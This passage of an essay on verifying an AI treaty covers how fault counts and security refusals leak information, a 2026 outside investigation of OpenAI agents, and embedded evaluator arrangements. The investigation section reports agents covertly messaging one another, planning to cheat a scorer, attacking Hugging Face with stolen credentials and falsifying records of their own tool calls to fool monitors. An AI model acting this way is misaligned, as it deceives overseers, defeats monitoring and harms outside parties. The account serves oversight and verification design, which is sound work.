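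Suppose the room carries out 10,000 checks a quarter, and joint tests have shown an average of two accidental faults per 10,000 checks. If the limit is six faults, accidental faults alone would exceed it in only about 0.5% of quarters. But six faults can carry more than the one bit each that Cankaya mentions, because the verifier also learns which checks failed. Six faults can fall among 10,000 checks in about 1.4 × 10²¹ ways, enough to carry 70 bits. If the room instead retried failed checks on its own and reported only the number of faults at the end of the quarter, the verifier would receive a number from zero to six, which carries less than 3 bits.

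A host could also abuse the fault allowance. It could make its computer disagree whenever the result was "prohibited", blocking six unwelcome results a quarter as supposed malfunctions. A fault should therefore never close a case. The check should be repeated on spare equipment in the room and, if that fails too, the case should go to the readers. Separate allowances for each side's computers, based on joint tests, would make this abuse harder. With three computers, the one that disagrees with the other two is usually the one to examine.

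Disputes leak information even when all the equipment works. If the host explains ten cases within a day and disputes the eleventh for a month, the verifier learns which project matters most. Daley warns that a series of compliance reports, even aggregate ones, could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a host has to consider what future AI systems might infer from stored reports. Releasing results in quarterly batches would hide some of this, but Daley also points out that detecting a prohibited training run after the host has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. Serious cases would therefore have to be released early, which would show that they were serious.

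### When the host refuses on security grounds

Suppose the host won't let readers open one of the 11 projects because it serves the navy. The agreement should treat this differently from a refusal to bring the files into the guarded room. Cankaya's draft treats a missing file as a failed check, and security concerns give little reason for an exception, since only the agreed output leaves the room. Letting people read the files is riskier, and even an honest host may have good reason to object.

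What the verifier can infer from a refusal depends on how often honest hosts refuse. If three of the ten lawful projects are military, the host might block all three, and it would certainly block the prohibited one. One of the four blocked projects would be prohibited, so a refusal would raise the chance of a violation from 9% to 25%. If only one lawful project is military, a refusal would raise it to 50%. In both cases, a refusal is grounds for further checks but not proof of a violation.

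If the agreement treated every refusal as innocent, a host could protect any prohibited project by giving it a military customer. But a state that runs military work on the same computers probably wouldn't sign an agreement that treated every refusal as a violation. The rule on managed access suggests a compromise in which a host may refuse but must offer other evidence. The host could let the panel ask one narrow question, such as whether any agent tested a new training method, and have a neutral computer in the room answer it. It could also account for the project's chip-hours, which would at least limit how large a violation could be.

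If the host refuses that too, the verifier could record the case as unresolved and respond in stages. Daley mentions enhanced inspection and suspending reciprocal market access as possible consequences. The agreement would also need a yearly limit on refusals, or a host could leave every serious case unresolved.

Refusals also reveal which projects are military. A verifier could challenge one lawful project after another to see which ones the host blocks, and 11 challenges would reveal up to 11 bits about the host's military work. Refusals should therefore go to the panel, and the verifier should learn only how many there were that year, unless a case remains unresolved. The number of challenges also needs a limit, which the verifier will want high and the host will want low because each challenge can reveal more about the host's work.

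## The nearest real case: outside investigators at OpenAI in 2026

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers went to OpenAI's premises and used an AI model to study more than a thousand transcripts of OpenAI's agents. This is the closest public case to the proposed arrangement, but it differs from it in large ways. The researchers could read the raw transcripts themselves, and used AI only because there was too much text for people to read. OpenAI removed what it wanted kept secret from their findings before they were published, whereas under the proposal an agreed model would do the redacting. There was also no agreement to verify, since OpenAI had invited the researchers in to find out what its agents had done.

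### The incident and the terms

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one particular flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. In under a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

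On 28 July METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones. The Decoder linked the proposal to the Hugging Face attack. The next day OpenAI agreed terms with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems.

The terms limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said publicly that its agents had used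 unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems either; they asked for data, and OpenAI chose what to hand over.

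### How much was missing

The investigators planned one two-day visit but made three visits, totaling six days, because they kept asking whether the data was complete.

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. It also gave them the contents of the message board, which recorded the same events, so they could check the transcripts against it. On the second visit, in early August, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the matching transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the attack activity.

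OpenAI then invited the investigators back in mid-August and used a much simpler rule to choose transcripts, supplying every ExploitGym run from that week that mentioned the board. This added about 1,200 transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action. With one message in 100 untraced, the true share of messages with no known author is probably below 5%, which fits Wijk and colleagues' estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They think the transcripts record only a little over 90% of that activity, because many have gaps or end early. The test also can't detect a missing agent that read the board but never wrote on it.

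The first selection left out most of the attack, though nobody seems to have hidden anything. A treaty verifier who let the host choose transcripts by keyword could therefore miss most of a project even if the host were honest. The remedy was a second record, which network taps could supply under a treaty. But OpenAI supplied both records in this case, and no commitments fixed either of them. The investigators had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. When OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted messages but couldn't rule it out.

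### The host's model as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

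The investigators ran twelve "sweeps" over the full set of transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. In each sweep, Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several sweeps.

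The credits come to about $300 per transcript. At that rate, a million transcripts would cost $300 million. An ordinary quarter's transcripts should cost far less, since these were unusually long and Sol went over them many times. But estimates based on short texts and simple questions probably understate the cost of reading long agent runs thoroughly.

Sol was also one of the models under investigation, responsible for about 5% of the activity. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have. They point out that Sol had cooperated with other agents on work it knew was unwanted, and that reading those agents' transcripts might have made it more inclined to side with them. Having another developer's model reread some of the transcripts would have been a fairly easy check.

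The errors the investigators did catch look more like poor judgement than deceit. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode never made clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The instruction in a treaty rubric to ignore claims of approval is meant to prevent this mistake. In other cases, agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

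Results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used a looser definition that also counted some tampering with the scorer.

The investigators called their AI agents "often unreliable". They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. Their experience is a fair argument for using a model to find passages for people to check, but a poor one for releasing the model's labels unchecked.

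### Altered records in 96 transcripts

On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had altered the record of their own tool calls, making parts of their transcripts false. An earlier sweep for general deception had missed this. Using a sweep aimed at tampering, they found clear evidence of it in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. The true number is probably higher, because this sweep also missed cases they already knew of, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

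All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests that were easy to spot. They looked for subtler or larger ones and found none, but better forgeries would also be harder to find. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they expected to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but under a treaty the transcripts really would be read.

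This weakens the case for basing labels on tool calls, because the transcript may not show the commands that actually ran, and a commitment would not reveal the difference. The host may not know the record is false, and could then fail an inspection because its own agents deceived it.

The agents at OpenAI openly discussed the tampering in their reasoning text and showed no interest in changing that text, which made detection easier. A treaty can't count on agents behaving this way, so it would be safer to make the record somewhere they can't reach. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. Later that month, it reported that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

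### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, putting each paraphrase in curly brackets and using angle brackets inside it where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. They also noted many of the cuts where they occurred, including some about how OpenAI had trained the internal model. An agreed model that releases redacted text could use the same markings, which are easy to add and keep readers from mistaking a paraphrase for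 evidence.

The investigators state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important cut, the investigators would have had to disclose there that something was missing. OpenAI could therefore delete an important fact, but it couldn't hide the deletion unless the investigators signed a false statement.

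The investigators' statement works well against a host that cuts too much, provided readers trust the people who sign it. But a cut counts only if it matters to the investigators' conclusions, so OpenAI could remove material on how training caused the behaviour without affecting the statement, because that question was out of scope. The statement also doesn't cover data that OpenAI never handed over, or anything the reading model overlooked. If Sol missed the most important transcript in the set, the statement would still be true. For a treaty, such a statement should come from vetted people who have read the originals.

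METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used nearly the same sentence for four companies. When reviewing an Anthropic risk report in March, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. When a reader asked what METR had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts by type, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of reasoning. Such a list is closer to a Vaughn index than a single sentence is. It tells readers more and reveals very little, so treaty parties would do better to require one.

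### Were the terms too restrictive?

Critics doubted that the result was independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and approved the questions, it could cut the text, and the investigators' future access depended on its goodwill. Some objected to the reading model, since a model biased in favour of the agents would fail when agents are really conspiring, which is the case that matters most. One critic wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another thought the three investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they learned that earlier activity was off limits.

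The investigators had conceded part of this in a footnote. They wrote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims, and said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set a strong precedent.

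On access to data, events mostly support the investigators. OpenAI repeated a test that made its first selection of data look poor, then supplied a far better selection. But each step was OpenAI's choice. When the investigators sent a detailed request for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI at first preferred to continue with the data they had, saying the rest would take too long to assemble. A host with a prohibited project could have stopped there. The critics' point about goodwill also seems right, and is largely conceded in the footnote. A treaty would have to make access a right, regardless of the last report's findings.

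### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised outside evaluators more lasting access. These "embedded" evaluators would work within the company and see roughly what an employee sees. At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

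The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve whole reports.

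Two sets of terms have since become public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms for a METR team that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November.

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
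|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Three people, six days | Six people | Six people, four months |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| What the company may cut | Any non-public information | Only narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
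| What evaluators may say about cuts | Whether anything important is missing | That the cuts are excessive | How the cuts affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's fixed categories are the closest to what a treaty would need, because both sides know in advance what the host may remove. However, Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture, partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. A verifier checking for prohibited work on model design would need to see that architecture.

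Apollo can publish information from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Treaty parties could adopt this rule for explanations a host gives in private.

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues they fall well short of employee-level access. The agreements are short pilots that give no access to the company's internal chat and restrict whom evaluators may talk to. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, and Transluce, another of the four groups, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the task most like a treaty verifier's.

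Anthropic's arrangements have critics too. Its first named evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, while a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thought six people were far too few to audit a leading AI company, and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

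Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a treaty that relies on interviews and whistleblowers to find unrecorded work would need to state what staff may tell a verifier and stop the host from punishing them for it.
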